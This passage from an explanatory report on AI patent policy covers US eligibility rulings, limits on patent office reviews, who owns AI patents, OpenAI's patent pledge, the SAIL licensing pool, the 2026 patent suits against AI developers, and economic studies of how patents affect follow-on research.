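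### The Supreme Court declines and Congress considers

The US Supreme Court could settle the disagreement between the patent office and the Federal Circuit, but it has shown no interest in doing so. In December 2025, it refused to hear Recentive's appeal. *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that the court turned away two more eligibility cases, both about computer-related inventions, on November 16, 2026. Refusing Recentive's appeal leaves the *Recentive* decision in force, but it does not mean that the justices agree with the Federal Circuit.

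C4IP, the campaign group for stronger patents that Iancu co-chairs, concludes in *Congress Should Pass PERA to Fix What the Supreme Court Unintentionally Broke* that only Congress can now change the law. PERA, the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, is the bill that the EFF and others opposed before the Senate, and it would replace the courts' exceptions with a list written by Congress. The version introduced in 2025 would bar patents on mathematical formulas on their own, thinking done entirely in a person's head, and unmodified human genes. It would also bar patents on business, financial, social and artistic processes, unless carrying them out practically requires a machine.

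That last condition would matter most for AI. Alice's patent would probably still fail, since people settled trades through middlemen long before computers. Dental Monitoring's method would probably be eligible because it is not a business process. Recentive's patents would lead to an argument about whether the invention was scheduling, which people can do by hand, or rescheduling within seconds as new data arrived, which they can't. All three inventions would still have to be new and not obvious.

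The full Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on patent eligibility on July 14, 2026. *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis, the bill's lead sponsor, was open to changing it to meet objections about patents on genes. The bill will lapse unless it is enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, when Tillis also leaves the Senate.

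### Harder to challenge a granted patent

If examiners grant more AI patents, the ease of cancelling bad ones matters more. The main alternative to a trial has been inter partes review, which Congress created in 2011 as a cheaper way to challenge a patent at the patent office. Challengers can rely only on earlier patents and publications. If a challenge has a reasonable chance of success, the office may open a review, in which the Board's judges hear both sides. The law does not require the office's director to open one, however strong the challenge.

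Since February 2025 the office has used this discretion to turn away many more challengers. Coke Morgan Stewart, then acting director, describes the changes in her speech *IP at a Crossroads* (2026). She removed limits on the office's freedom to refuse a review when a court was already hearing the dispute. Challengers then had to pass a separate stage where the office considered policy reasons for refusal, and later in 2025 the director took over the final decision from the Board.

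One of those policy reasons is "settled expectations", the idea that owners and investors have come to rely on a patent that has been in force for a long time. In 2025 the office generally treated six years as long enough. Google asked the Supreme Court to reject this doctrine. *SCOTUS Heeds SG's Call to Deny Google's Challenge of PTAB Settled Expectations* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that the justices declined in October 2026. *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Intel, Google challenge* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that in December they also turned away an appeal by Intel and Google against the office's limits on reviews.

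Manatt's *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later* (2026) gives figures for US government financial years, which begin in October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of challenges that led to a review | 68% | 50% | 38% (by June) |
| New challenges filed | 1,250 | 1,361 | 355 (first nine months) |

The fall in new challenges may matter more than the refusals, because it suggests that many companies no longer think filing them is worthwhile. Some have switched to an older procedure, ex parte reexamination, in which a challenger submits evidence but then has few chances to answer the owner's arguments. Manatt cites 315 requests for reexamination in the second quarter of 2026, 160% more than a year earlier. Stewart thinks this procedure may be the "sweet spot" between protecting owners and correcting mistakes. It spares both sides the cost of a contested hearing, but it has no fixed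 deadline, so a lawsuit that waits for the result may be delayed for a long time.

Stewart defends the limits by arguing that large companies used reviews to wear down smaller ones. A challenge often costs much less to bring than to defend against, and a single patent may be a start-up's most valuable asset. Owners could also face one review after another during a lawsuit over the same patent. These problems are real, but the patent office could address them by refusing repeated challenges. Refusing a first challenge because the patent is old protects the owner even if the office should never have granted the patent.

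The limits on inter partes review also fit poorly with Squires's approach to eligibility. He wants the obviousness test to screen out more applications, but inter partes review was the cheapest way to test obviousness thoroughly after a patent had issued. Under both policies together, more AI patent applications pass the eligibility test, and if an examiner then misses an important earlier paper, the mistake is less likely to be corrected.

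The settled-expectations doctrine does little yet for recent AI patents, since one granted in 2024 will not be six years old until 2030. It mostly protects older software patents, some of which their owners can use against AI products. Amazon defeated Rensselaer's patent, which dated from 2007, by arguing in court that it was abstract. A company facing a similar patent today might have no other inexpensive defence.

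### Who gains from each change

Since 2025, US policy has moved towards more AI patents and, at the patent office, stronger ones. In court, AI patents are still as vulnerable to eligibility challenges as before, and *Recentive* has made patents on applications of AI more vulnerable.

| Change | Likely effect on AI patents | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| *Recentive* and later rulings | Fewer patents on applying AI survive a lawsuit | Companies that get sued, large and small |
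| *Desjardins* | More patents on training methods and model design | Applicants that do research on models, such as Google |
| *Emotional Perception* | Fewer early refusals in the UK, with later hurdles unsettled | Applicants in the UK |
| Limits on inter partes review | Granted patents are harder to cancel | Owners who sue, including small inventors and patent assertion entities |
| PERA, if Congress passes it | More patents, and fewer early dismissals of lawsuits | Owners of patents on applications of AI |

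Google gained from *Desjardins* as a patent applicant, but as a frequent defendant it lost its appeals over inter partes review. Large technology companies therefore have mixed interests in patent law, as they did in 2014.

A start-up with a new way to train models has a better chance of getting a patent than it would have had in 2024, though it would need money to defend the patent in court. A start-up that applies someone else's model to dentistry or television can expect little patent protection in American courts, and so can its rivals. If it is sued for infringement, it may still get the case dismissed early by arguing that the invention was not eligible for a patent. If that fails, it will probably have to pay for a trial.

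Stewart worries that a future director could undo the limits on challenges, and a future director could also undo *Desjardins*. But a new policy would not cancel patents the office had already granted, and some of those could stay in force into the 2040s.

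## Who holds AI patents and how they are used

The leading AI companies own very few of the patents that these policy changes strengthen. Most AI patents belong to older technology companies, Chinese institutions, and businesses that use AI more than they build it. Patent owners that have no AI model can still sue companies that do, and several filed such lawsuits in 2026.

### Who files the most

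WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts patent families in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. A patent family is all the filings, in any country, that cover one invention. The report counts a family when a patent office first publishes it, so the total includes applications that are still pending or that examiners will reject. There were 18,862 new families in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025, more in those two years than in the previous ten.

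The table shows some of the largest owners. Fewer patent families were produced from 2014 to 2023 than in 2024 and 2025 combined (56,670), so the total for 2014 to 2025 is below 113,340. Each share is calculated using 113,340 as the total and is therefore a minimum.

| Owner | Generative AI families, 2014–2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) | 2,985 | 2.6% |
| Tencent (China) | 2,702 | 2.4% |
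| Ping An, an insurer (China) | 2,240 | 2.0% |
| Baidu (China) | 1,902 | 1.7% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1,396 | 1.2% |
| State Grid, an electricity company (China) | 1,144 | 1.0% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent (US) | 1,083 | 1.0% |
| Microsoft (US) | 865 | 0.8% |
| IBM (US) | 821 | 0.7% |
| Nvidia (US) | 497 | 0.4% |

*Inventing AI* (2026), by IFI CLAIMS, which sells patent data, covers all of AI and counts patent applications rather than families. It reports 209,518 applications worldwide in 2025, with Samsung first at 2,162, followed by Huawei at 1,822 and Google at 1,672. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) cites IFI's count of 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, up 83% in three years, though grants in the United States have begun to level off.

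WIPO and IFI use different keywords and technical categories to identify AI patents, which partly explains why their figures differ. WIPO finds more than 435,000 AI families for 2025, over twice IFI's number of applications, although a count of families should be lower because one family can contain several applications. Generative AI makes up 8.7% of WIPO's total and 23% of IFI's.

### What the counts say about control

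Generative AI patents are spread among many owners, so nobody controls the field by owning most of them. The five largest owners hold about 10% of the patent families, and the 25 largest hold about 21%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of all companies' percentage shares. Ownership of generative AI patents scores below 60 on this measure. A market with four equal companies scores 2,500, and US merger guidelines treat a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

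That is only partly reassuring, because royalty stacking can occur when patents have many separate owners. A low score rules out a monopoly over the whole stock of patents, but a developer may still need licences from dozens of companies.

Most of these patents also apply in just one country. Chinese applicants, for their part, file mostly at home. Only about 9% of the patent families published in 2025 had filings in two or more jurisdictions, though that share may rise because applicants often file abroad later.

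Many owners don't think their patents are worth keeping. Calvin and Leung cite 2018 figures showing that Chinese owners let 37% of their full "invention" patents lapse early, and 61% of a weaker type that examiners barely check, compared with 15% for American patents. Chinese researchers could earn government payments for filing, whatever the merit of the invention. SoftBank filed nearly all the patent families behind its lead in 2023. They appeared in 2025, so this one company accounts for about a sixth of that year's worldwide increase.

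A count also weights every patent equally. Google obtained a US patent on the transformer in 2019 and another in 2023 on the simplified version that GPT-style models use. In WIPO's table, such a patent counts the same as one on scheduling power line repairs. If courts upheld Google's two patents and read them broadly, they could matter more than all of SoftBank's patents.

### How little the frontier developers file

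OpenAI filed 35 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025, including 27 in the United States, according to IFI CLAIMS. Anthropic filed eight, including seven in the United States. IFI found no patents belonging to DeepSeek or Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic together filed about one in every 5,000 of the year's AI applications. Google filed nearly 40 times as many as the two combined.

The exact numbers are uncertain. WIPO, which uses IFI's data, gives 35 as OpenAI's total filings by late 2025, not its filings for that year. Some applications are also missing from public counts. The law firm MBHB points out in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that applications are usually published after 18 months, and that an applicant can sometimes ask the office not to publish at all. But OpenAI would need more than a thousand unpublished applications to match Google.

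OpenAI's patents mostly cover product features, such as ways to edit text or generate code. PatentVest, which sells patent analysis, says that none of them covers a model's architecture, its initial training or a method of alignment. WIPO interprets the small portfolio as a sign that OpenAI relies on secrecy and speed. An investor who had ranked developers by patents would have put Anthropic and OpenAI near the bottom, yet IFI advises investors to study patents before betting on the winner of the AI race.

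### Patents as a deterrent

In 2020 the large technology companies were patenting AI heavily while giving much of their research away. Calvin and Leung attribute this to defensive patenting, in which a company collects patents so that it can countersue anyone who sues it. Suzanne Michel, a patent lawyer at Google, said in 2013, "You have to have a massive portfolio of your own". She compared the situation to mutually assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

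A simplified example shows when the threat works. Company A is thinking of suing company B and expects to win $50 million. Every lawsuit costs each side $20 million in legal fees.

| Situation | What B could win by countersuing | Does B countersue? | A's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are large companies with many patents | $50 million | Yes | Loses $40 million |
| B is a start-up with a few patents | $10 million | No, because the fees are higher | Gains $30 million |
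| A owns patents but sells no products | Nothing | No | Gains $30 million |

A start-up could rarely pay $50 million, but A might value driving it out of the market just as much. Defensive patents therefore protect large companies from each other, but they do little for a small company facing a large one and nothing against a patent assertion entity.

A company can also become more willing to sue over patents as it ages. If its sales collapse, it has less to lose from a countersuit. Boldrin and Levine saw this pattern in Microsoft's campaign against Android phones.

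Holding patents to deter lawsuits is expensive even when nobody sues. At the fees Calvin and Leung list, a large company paid $12,600 to keep one US patent in force for its full term, and Google had more than 50,000 patents. Companies paid much more when deterrence failed. Calvin and Leung report that Apple and Google each spent more on patent litigation in 2011 than on research and development, though for Google this is plausible only if the total includes the roughly $12 billion price of Motorola.

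Google said it held its AI patents defensively, and its handling of its transformer patents fits that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all built their models on the transformer, and Google has competed with them instead of suing to stop them. But Google isn't bound to continue this restraint. A future management with a weaker business could decide to enforce the patents, which will last until the late 2030s.

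### OpenAI's promise

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), which was already drawing criticism in October 2024, OpenAI promises to use its patents "only" defensively. The promise stops applying to anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

MBHB objects mainly to those last words. A start-up that copies a patented feature and sells it for half the price harms OpenAI in the ordinary sense of the word, and a critic might too. OpenAI presumably wanted to keep the right to act against people who attack its systems or defraud its customers, but a narrower phrase could have covered them. As written, the exception could cancel the promise in the case that matters most to a competitor.

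The firm also objects that a statement on a website isn't a contract. OpenAI can change it at any time, and a buyer of the patents might not have to honour it. MBHB's conclusion that the promise would be no defence in court is too strong. US judges can refuse to let a patent owner sue someone who reasonably relied on its assurances and would be harmed if the suit went ahead. But the defence depends on the facts of each case, and withdrawing a promise can limit it. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic. A British court ruled in 2024 that the promise did not protect sales by Pfizer and BioNTech after Moderna changed its position in March 2022.

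A competitor planning a product for the next ten years would be unwise to rely on the wording of OpenAI's promise. But OpenAI gave up little by publishing it, since it had only 11 US patents when MBHB wrote. A rival is far more likely to be hindered by OpenAI's secrecy or terms of use, which the promise doesn't affect, than by its patents.

### The Shared AI License Foundation

In April 2026, Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the drug company Genentech set up the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), whose members license certain AI patents to one another. The software companies Block and Figma have also joined, and ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* (2026) lists eBay and TD Bank as board observers.

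Members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties, with discounts for small companies. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes the licence as worldwide and non-exclusive, but a member cannot transfer it or pass it on. It covers foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, as well as training methods and supporting software. It excludes hardware, applications, user interfaces and versions of a model for a particular field. The imaginary patent on a rising threshold would probably be covered, but a patent on checking dental aligners from photographs would not.

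Members of the Shared AI License Foundation may be sharing far fewer AI patents than reported. The MLex journalist Steve Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, writes that members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI. But according to a foundation press release, members have filed or acquired 33,000 patent families since 2019, and the release doesn't limit that number to AI. Scherer also reports an estimate by the data company LexisNexis that only 4.3% of IBM's portfolio, 3% of Microsoft's and 1.7% of Meta's would qualify. If about 4% of the 33,000 qualified, the members would be sharing roughly 1,300 families.

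By the same estimate, IBM supplies 60.2% of the qualifying patents, Microsoft 31.7% and Anthropic 0.3%. This is a very good deal for Anthropic, which has tens of billions of dollars in revenue that a patent owner could claim a share of, and very few patents to countersue with. For $25,000 a year, IBM and Microsoft, two of the companies best equipped to sue it over its models, have agreed not to sue over the patents the licence covers.

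The licence may also protect members from some assertion entities. SAIL predicts that patents will "inevitably" end up with firms that make no products. In the United States, a patent's buyer generally has to respect licences the previous owner granted, so members should stay protected if IBM later sells a patent that the licence covers. The licence does not protect them against patents that no member ever owned.

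Whether SAIL makes it easier for newcomers to compete depends on what they bring to it. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and no patents would pay at most 0.06% of its revenue and no longer have to worry about IBM's patents on training methods, which is much better than negotiating with IBM alone. But if a start-up that had found a way to run language models at half the usual cost joined, Microsoft and Meta could use the method for free, and the start-up would have given away the only thing it had to sell. It would probably stay out, and Microsoft would then be free to sue it.

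SAIL also has some control over who may join. Its managing director, Linda Biel, told Scherer that SAIL had not ruled out Chinese companies but did not want to admit "somebody who might have a history of not respecting IP rights". That could exclude the developers who provide most of the open-weight competition. Yehua Zhang, a lawyer who practises in China, has suggested that China set up a similar arrangement. If each group shared patents only among its members, those companies would benefit, but everyone else could be worse off.

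For now, too many major AI companies are outside SAIL for it to be much of a cartel. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, xAI and Amazon were all outside it in April. Members still have no licence from Google, which owns more generative AI patents than any other American company. Scherer (2026), in *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook*, reports that SAIL was still looking for members at the end of May.

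### The Linux precedent

SAIL's organizers modelled it on the Open Invention Network, which IBM, Red Hat, Sony and others founded in 2005 to protect Linux. The network's members agree not to use their patents against Linux and related open-source software, and get the same assurance from other members. It now has thousands of members, including Google. Microsoft, once a leading opponent of Linux, joined in 2018. By then its cloud business depended on Linux.

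The Open Invention Network's success gives some support to the hope that SAIL's membership will "snowball", as Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, put it to Scherer. Each new member makes the licence more valuable to the next. But the network's members all use the same free software, which a lawsuit would damage, whereas Anthropic and Meta sell competing models. Google gains from a healthy Linux, but apart from its stake in Anthropic, it has no similar reason to help that company's engineers.

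Industries have shared patents in less generous ways. Marks & Clerk's *SAIL Foundation* traces patent sharing back to the mid-19th-century sewing machine industry. The sewing machine companies charged other manufacturers a fee on each machine, so customers paid for the agreement between patent owners. SAIL is more open because it charges no such fee, but its licence benefits only companies that join.

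### The lawsuits of 2026

On November 12, 2026, a Texas company called Flinn AI Technologies sued OpenAI and Anthropic in Delaware. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* says the patents cover attention, the technique by which a model decides which parts of its input matter most at each step. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic*, a post whose analysis ChatGPT wrote from the two complaints, Flinn relies on the same five patents against both companies. The post says the patents contain 1,080 claims in total, and that Flinn uses a small selection of them to allege that features including reasoning, memory, search and coding agents infringe.

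Flinn's patents all issued in 2025, but the applications date back to August 2015 and January 2016. A gap this long usually means that the owner filed continuations, which are later applications that keep the date and description of the first one but can contain new claims. An owner can watch what other companies sell and write claims to match, as long as the original description supports them. A developer can therefore face a new patent from an old application after its product is already on the market. The 20-year term still runs from the original filing, so the patents should expire by about 2036.

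Flinn's first application came almost two years before Google published the transformer, which helps Flinn, but attention is older than both. Researchers in Montreal and Bremen described it for machine translation in September 2014, and in March 2015 a Facebook team described a network that attends to its memory several times before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably argue that the claims were already known or obvious from such papers. They may also argue that the claims are abstract, or that their models leave out one of the claimed steps. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

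OpenAI was already facing a similar suit. Quinn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* that Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued it in eastern Texas on August 31 over another five patents, asking for royalties and increased damages.

The inventors behind Flinn's patents, Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny, worked together at ManyWorlds, a machine learning company that Fortune used in 2015 to show how patents can help a small business stay open. The other plaintiff's name suggests a link to ManyWorlds. If so, people who value patents for protecting small inventors and, ten years later, people who dislike patent lawsuits could cite the same patents as examples. Whether the suits are fair depends on whether Flinn and Moneypenny disclosed something new that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A judge may decide the case without answering that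 question.

Universities have sued as well. The research foundation that licenses the University of Tennessee's inventions sued Anthropic in July over patents on neural networks inspired by neuroscience. The Sociable (2026) reports that it wants damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement. GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists Anthropic as a party to an earlier patent suit, from October 2025, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, although the Reuters journalist Blake Brittain describes the foundation's suit as apparently the first patent case against Anthropic. Patents have not been the company's most expensive legal problem. On the day the foundation sued, a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case.

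Some patent suits fail quickly. In May 2026 a California judge dismissed one against OpenAI because the patents, which were on turning text into video, covered an abstract idea (Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026)).

Lawyers expect more AI patent lawsuits. Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*, reports that MIT has sued Microsoft twice and Amazon once since May. The latest suit concerns Adams Bridge, a Microsoft chip design that protects data centres with encryption, so it relates to AI only because AI has made data centres valuable. One patent lawyer compared the trend to the lawsuits that followed the internet boom, and another mentioned Wi-Fi and smartphones. The comparison is sensible, although their business would profit from more lawsuits. A patent on a technique that nobody sells is worth little, and AI now earns enough for old patents to be worth enforcing.

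### Three forecasts from 2020

Calvin and Leung described three possible futures, and part of each has since come true. In the first, the large companies keep patenting for defence and sharing their research, and patent assertion entities remain a nuisance. The truce between large companies has largely held, since the leading developers have not fought one another over AI patents, but research sharing has declined. Calvin and Leung thought competition for researchers would keep companies open, yet OpenAI and Anthropic now recruit many of the best people while publishing much less.

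In their second scenario, one large company starts suing and the others become secretive to protect themselves. Companies did become more secretive, but commercial competition was enough to cause this. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, well before the lawsuits of 2026. They also suggested that IBM might sue first, because it had many AI patents and a struggling main business, but IBM instead helped found SAIL.

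SAIL resembles their third scenario, in which developers pool their patents. They also hoped a pool could enforce ethical standards, for example by refusing licences to makers of autonomous weapons. Patents would be a weak tool for this in the United States, where the government and its contractors can use any patented invention and pay for it afterwards. Competitors that jointly refused to deal with someone could also face an antitrust suit.

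### Who is at risk

OpenAI and Anthropic are attractive targets for patent lawsuits because they earn so much and own so few patents. A royalty of 0.5% on Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion would come to $405 million a year. But a company that size can pay for a long trial, settle, or buy patents to use in countersuits, as Google did when it bought Motorola Mobility. Plaintiffs without a competing product also find it hard to get an injunction, so patents are mainly a financial cost for these companies.

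xAI and DeepSeek, the newest developers at the frontier, both caught up with established rivals, although IFI could find no patents belonging to either. This suggests that a developer doesn't need patents to reach the frontier, and it is fairly strong evidence that patents have not kept newcomers out so far. It doesn't show whether demands for licence fees ever led a developer to give up before launching a model, because companies rarely announce such decisions.

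Patent suits are a greater threat to smaller companies. In May 2026 the owner of a single neural network patent sued five companies that make transcription and customer service products (Weld, 2026, *5 AI Cos. Sued Over Neural Network Patent In Delaware*). If defending such a suit costs $4 million, that is 10% of a year's revenue for a start-up with revenue of $40 million, and about 0.005% for Anthropic. The start-up may settle even if it would probably win.

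Direct competitors are also suing each other over applications of AI, possibly to remove a rival. HeartFlow, which uses AI to diagnose heart disease, has accused Cleerly of infringing six patents and of using secrets that Cleerly's founder learned as a HeartFlow consultant. Cleerly calls the claims baseless (Finnegan's *Heartflow Accuses Rival of Building Competing AI Heart Tech on Stolen Secrets* (2026)). In legal software, AI.Law has sued Eve Legal over its use of AI to draft documents (Law360's *Eve Legal Accused By AI.Law Of Infringing AI Drafting Tech*). A plaintiff that sells a competing product has a better chance of an injunction than Flinn does, so these suits could take a product off the market. SAIL leaves out applications, so it would not help the defendants, but *Recentive* might if the patents only apply ordinary machine learning to a new task.

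A patent owner can sue a business, such as a hospital or a bank, for running a downloaded open-weight model, because using a patented method is infringement even if somebody else designed the software. Large vendors of closed models often agree to defend business customers against such claims, but someone who downloads a free model usually gets no such promise. Some open licences offer limited protection. For example, Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes permission to use any of Alibaba's own patents that the release would otherwise infringe, but not patents held by others, such as Flinn or Google.

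## What studies show about patents, research and follow-on invention

The patent suits of 2026 may cost AI companies a lot of money without changing how much research anyone does. The best studies of whether patents help or hinder research look for cases where something close to chance decided who had a patent. Simply comparing patented and unpatented inventions would be misleading, because people patent the inventions they expect to be valuable, and valuable inventions attract more follow-on research anyway.

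Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, lists three effects that economists would need to measure: the effect of published patents on other people's research, the effect of stronger patents on the amount of new research, and the effect of patents on existing inventions on follow-on inventions. The strongest evidence is about the third effect. There is hardly any evidence about the second, as Budish and colleagues found.

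### When judges strike down a patent

The US appeals court for patent cases uses a computer to assign judges at random, in panels of three that decide by majority. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, used this random assignment to study 1,357 of the court's decisions from 1983 to 2008 on whether a patent was valid. The court invalidated at least part of the patent in 39% of them. Some judges voted against the patent in about a quarter of their cases and others in about three-quarters, so an owner's chances depended partly on which judges were assigned.

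Suppose each judge on one panel votes to invalidate 30% of the time, and each judge on another does so 60% of the time. If the judges vote independently, the first panel will invalidate about 22% of its patents and the second about 65%. The two groups of patents are alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the judges. Suppose later patents cite the first group an average of 11.1 times each and the second 13.2 times, a difference of 2.1. Dividing that by the 43-point gap in invalidation rates gives an effect of about five extra citations per invalidated patent.

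Citations in later patents were the main measure of follow-on invention. Applicants have to cite a relevant earlier patent even if a court has invalidated it, so invalidation alone doesn't lower the count. Galasso and Schankerman found that citations by other owners rose by about 50% in the five years after an invalidation. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that companies were doing new research and not just reacting to news of the court case. The effect was close to zero for patents more than 15 years old when the court ruled, which had little time left to block anyone.

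A simple comparison of surviving and invalidated patents shows no such increase, probably because owners fight hardest for patents on the most promising technology. Those patents are more likely to survive and would attract more citations in any case, which hides the effect of invalidation.

The average also hides large differences between fields.

| Field | Estimated change in citations after invalidation |
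|---|---|
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | +320% |
| Electronics | +203% |
| Computers and communications | +178% |
| Drugs, chemicals and mechanical inventions | No significant effect |

In the first three fields, products typically combine many patented parts and ownership is scattered, as in a patent thicket. The figures in the table come from a calculation in which the effect can vary with those two features. When Galasso and Schankerman analysed each field separately, they still found the effect in computers and medical instruments, but not in electronics.

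Nearly all of the increase came from small companies building on the patents of large ones. When the invalidated patent belonged to an owner with more than 102 recent patents, citations to it by owners with only a handful of patents rose by about 520%. Invalidating smaller owners' patents had no significant effect. This supports the complaint that start-ups have too few patents to trade for licences.

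Given the study's margins of error, the overall increase could be anywhere from about 3% to 121%, and the 520% figure could be as low as 50%. But other evidence is consistent with these estimates. In medical instruments, invalidation also led to more requests for official approval of new devices, while in drugs it had no significant effect on the number of clinical trials.

Only about one US patent in 2,000 reached this court in the 1980s and 1990s, and those were unusually valuable, so invalidating an ordinary patent would probably have less effect. The owners had also already made their inventions when the judges ruled. Galasso and Schankerman stress that in a country without patents, some of those owners might never have done the research, and small companies might have had more trouble attracting investors. They would rather make licensing easier in the fields where it fails than weaken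 patents in general.

### Celera's genes and patented genes

Celera, a private company, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome, and published an incomplete draft in 2001. It used contracts to protect genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Each gene lost this protection once the public project had sequenced it too, and all had lost it by 2003.

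In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) followed 1,682 Celera genes. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to human traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in the same year. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because part of the public project had started with genes of known medical importance, leaving Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also tracked the same genes over time, and found that scientists published more about them once Celera's protection ended and the data was free. She then compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. There was no sign in earlier publications that scientists had considered either group more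 promising. The number of papers published each year on the second group soon caught up, but scientists' knowledge of those genes stayed roughly a year behind. She estimates the overall loss of research and product development at 20% to 30%.

The study assumes that Celera would have entered the race even without protection for its data. The public project had planned to finish in 2005, but moved the date to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If Celera joined because it hoped to sell its data, the protection may have delayed research on 6% of human genes while speeding it up on many of the rest. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment could have rewarded Celera without restricting research.

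Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, reached a different result for actual gene patents. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. The patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so Sampat and Williams used two methods to correct for this. With both, they found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on work.

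Both studies can be right, because Celera controlled access to its data. Researchers had to accept its terms before they could see the data, and could not pass it on. By contrast, anyone can read a sequence published in a patent, and university scientists often ignore patents in their daily work.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Williams compared restricted genes with free ones, while Sampat and Williams compared genes whose patent applications succeeded with genes whose applications didn't. A cautious company might have avoided both groups in the later study while the applications were pending. That study would then correctly find that winning the patent made little difference, even if the possibility of a patent had deterred some companies.

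An average effect near zero can also include a few harmful cases. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other American laboratories from offering tests for them, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring DNA can't be patented.

### What a first patent does for a start-up

Patent examiners differ in strictness, and applicants can't choose their examiner. Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist (2020), in *What is a Patent Worth?*, used this to study start-ups applying for their first US patent from 2001 onwards. Start-ups that won a patent because they drew a lenient examiner had, on average, 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth five years later. They also later produced more and better inventions of their own.

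The patent helped mainly by making it easier to raise money from venture capitalists, banks and stock-market investors. Farre-Mensa and colleagues report in a research brief that a second patent had no statistically significant effect on venture funding. The first patent therefore seems to help largely by convincing investors who don't know the company that it has an invention of its own. That fits Arrow's point that it is hard to sell an idea without giving it away.

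Comparisons that don't rely on chance to determine which start-ups get patents find much larger differences. The blog post *Why Patents?* cites a European study in which start-ups with patents were 6.4 times as likely to raise institutional venture capital. Part of that difference probably arises because promising start-ups are more likely both to apply for patents and to attract investors.

The examiner study measures what happens to start-ups that win patents but not to their rivals. If a start-up grows by taking customers from a competitor, or raises money that would otherwise have gone to another start-up, the country as a whole may gain little. The result also applies only to borderline applications, since a very strong one would succeed with almost any examiner and a hopeless one would fail. If the patent office started approving nearly everything, investors would learn much less from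 a first patent.

### Changing the rules for a company or a country

A 1956 antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license about 7,800 patents free of charge, whereas judges and examiners rule on patents one at a time. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by Martin Watzinger and colleagues, studies the settlement's effects by comparing citations to AT&T's patents with citations to similar patents owned by other companies.

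Follow-on invention increased for many years, but only outside telephone equipment. AT&T's local telephone companies bought most of their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, so a rival that used AT&T's patents to build a better telephone exchange had hardly any potential customers. In other industries, newcomers could reach customers. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, later credited the antitrust case with helping to start the independent chip industry.

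The settlement also barred AT&T from most businesses outside telephones. Newcomers in those businesses got both the patents and an assurance that AT&T would not compete with them, and it's hard to separate the two effects. The case also doesn't show how AT&T would have behaved if it had always expected to give its patents away. Its telephone monopoly paid for research before and after the settlement, whereas an ordinary company with the same expectation might have done less research.

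Petra Moser's *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005) compares countries with and without patent laws, using data on nearly 15,000 exhibits from the world's fairs of 1851 in London and 1876 in Philadelphia. A few countries had no patent law, including Switzerland in both years and the Netherlands in 1876. Inventors there still produced many new things, but they concentrated on fewer industries than inventors in countries with patent laws. They focused especially on scientific instruments and food processing, where they could protect their inventions well without patents, for instance by keeping a recipe secret.

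The countries without patent laws were few and small, and they differed from the others in other ways too. Switzerland, for example, was already known for its watches. Swiss inventors could also apply for patents abroad. But the pattern makes sense, and Galasso and Schankerman cite Moser's work when they predict that abolishing patents would push research towards inventions that are easy to keep secret and hard to copy. If that's right, ending AI patents might leave the amount of AI research much the same but shift it further towards closed models.

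### Software before and after *Alice*

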